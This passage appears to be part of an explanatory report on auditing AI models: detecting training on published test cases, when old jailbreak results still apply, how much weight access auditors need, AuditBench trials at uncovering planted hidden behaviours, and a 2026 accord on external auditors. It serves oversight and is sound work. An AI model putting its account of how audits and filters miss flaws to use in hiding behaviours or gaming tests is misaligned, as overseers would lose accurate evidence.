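An evaluator can detect training on published test cases by writing new cases of the same kinds and comparing the two failure rates. If a model fails on 1 percent of the published cases and 8 percent of equally difficult new ones, the developer has probably trained on the published set or on something close to it. An evaluator who tests the model through the developer's servers reveals every new case to the developer, so either the contract has to forbid the developer to keep the cases or train on them, or the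 evaluator has to write new ones for each audit.

Hits can also go out of date, because an update may fix them, so rerunning the confirmed hits is a sensible first check on a new version. If they still work, the evaluator has current evidence with little effort. If they have all stopped working, the evaluator should try variations before concluding that the flaw is gone.

Old tests that found no flaw are harder to apply to a new version. Suppose that testing has lowered the chance of a flaw to 5 percent, and that an update has a 10 percent chance of introducing it and never removes it. The chance is then 14.5 percent before anyone has tested the new version. The 10 percent is invented, but the real figure should depend on how much the update changes the model. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, jailbreak results stayed far more alike after a new round of safety training than after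 a new pretraining run. An evaluator should therefore discount old results more heavily when the developer has pretrained a new model, even if the product name stays the same.

An evaluator without the weights often can't tell what has changed in a system. A company can add or remove a filter without changing the weights, so an attack may fail only because a filter blocked it. In that case, the network still has the flaw, and so does any product that uses it without the filter.

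### How much access auditors need

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because no finite number of queries can guarantee that a system has no failures without further assumptions. With the weights, an auditor can calculate attacks instead of guessing at them, and can discover kinds of attack, such as strings of meaningless text, that a person or a query-based search would rarely find. An auditor who can train a copy of the model a little further may also uncover abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

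Casper and colleagues add that looking inside a model can give evidence that it lacks a behavior. Suppose a chatbot may tailor its answers to a user's politics. Queries can only produce examples in which it seems not to. If a program that reads the model's internal numbers couldn't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't treat them differently. The program would have to be able to find the information if it were there, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

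Another reason to want the weights is that they let an evaluator attack a model's internal representation. Casper and colleagues think that some failures are easier to find this way than through the input, so a model that withstands these attacks gives more assurance. Gupta and colleagues found that such attacks hardly ever transferred between models from different developers, so a surrogate can't replace the target in this kind of test.

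Companies object mainly that access could expose trade secrets or lead to leaks. If someone stole the weights during an audit, the developer would lose its investment, and others could misuse the model. In 2021, Google lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act and argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim was also about source code, which reveals much less about a neural network's behaviour than the weights do.

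Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get. They argue that it protects proprietary technology, that it costs less than deeper access and so allows more frequent testing, and that the same tests still work after the developer changes its training methods. But they acknowledge that queries cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Where queries are not enough, they suggest adding partial access to a model's internals or evidence from related open models. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about how much access should be normal.

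To address concerns about leaks, Casper and colleagues propose keeping the weights on the developer's computers. Auditors could run their own analyses remotely through a controlled interface, or work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, already inspects nuclear sites in person. Remote access could still expose the weights, since some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct them. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which developers can object to particular requests.

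Recent experiments give some support to the defenders of querying. Liu and Yang also had GPT-6 Astra audit two of their neural networks with the weights available. Its formulas accounted for 95.1 percent of the variation in the predictions, compared with 94.7 percent when it could only query the same networks. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered the models' internals did worse overall than the best tools that did not, though they helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit. One such tool, meant to make models more honest by altering their internal numbers, lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent.

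However, AuditBench does not show that an auditor can do without special access. Its most successful "black-box" tools actually need grey-box access, because they wrote part of the model's reply for it or had it continue raw text, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. With ordinary chat alone, the agent missed nearly two thirds of the hidden behaviours. The weaker results of the white-box tools may also reflect the agent's limits, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use a tool enough or to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. They did not test attacks calculated from gradients, which are central to Casper and colleagues' argument.

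Both studies also planted behaviours that show up fairly often, so neither tests how well queries find very rare failures. Uesato and colleagues found their humanoid agents' very rare falls quickly because they had records of earlier failures in training. Casper and colleagues call access to such records *outside-the-box* access, which also covers training data, documentation and the results of a developer's internal tests.

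If a developer disclosed which earlier models the target descends from, which public test sets it trained on, which filters surround the network, and when each of these last changed, an evaluator could choose a better surrogate and would know which misses to discount. These disclosures may be the most useful addition to a black-box audit for the effort they require. The developer could make them without revealing the weights, although it might consider some of the information a trade secret. The evaluator would also have to trust the answers or find a way to check them.

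### What auditors get under the 2026 accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to bring in outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to Mascellino's summary, each company should set up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee the results. The companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

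An auditor can assess controls without testing a model. For example, the auditor might confirm that a company runs its jailbreak tests on schedule and fixes what they reveal, without trying any new jailbreaks. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show whether the tests are any good. A White House statement of 3 December describes the job more broadly. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

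The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments with dates, none of which concerns what the auditors may see. A company could therefore meet the deadline whether it gives its auditor the weights or only query access to the finished product.

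Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A firm that helped design a company's controls could later report favorably on them, or agree to an audit too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai also wants auditors to state what they excluded, which would let readers see how few kinds of failure a clean result covers.

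Some laws are more specific about independence. According to Cen and Alur's survey of audit requirements, the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and bars any auditor from serving more than ten years in a row. The act also gives some researchers special access to data and systems, but it applies to platforms and was not written for testing language models.

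The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Its text says the steps might later become law, and the companies already take some of them or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserves so much faith.

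Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The companies release new models every few months, so an auditor may report on a version that customers no longer use. Desai mentions another arrangement, by the American accountants' institute and the certification body AIUC, which combines a standard audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.
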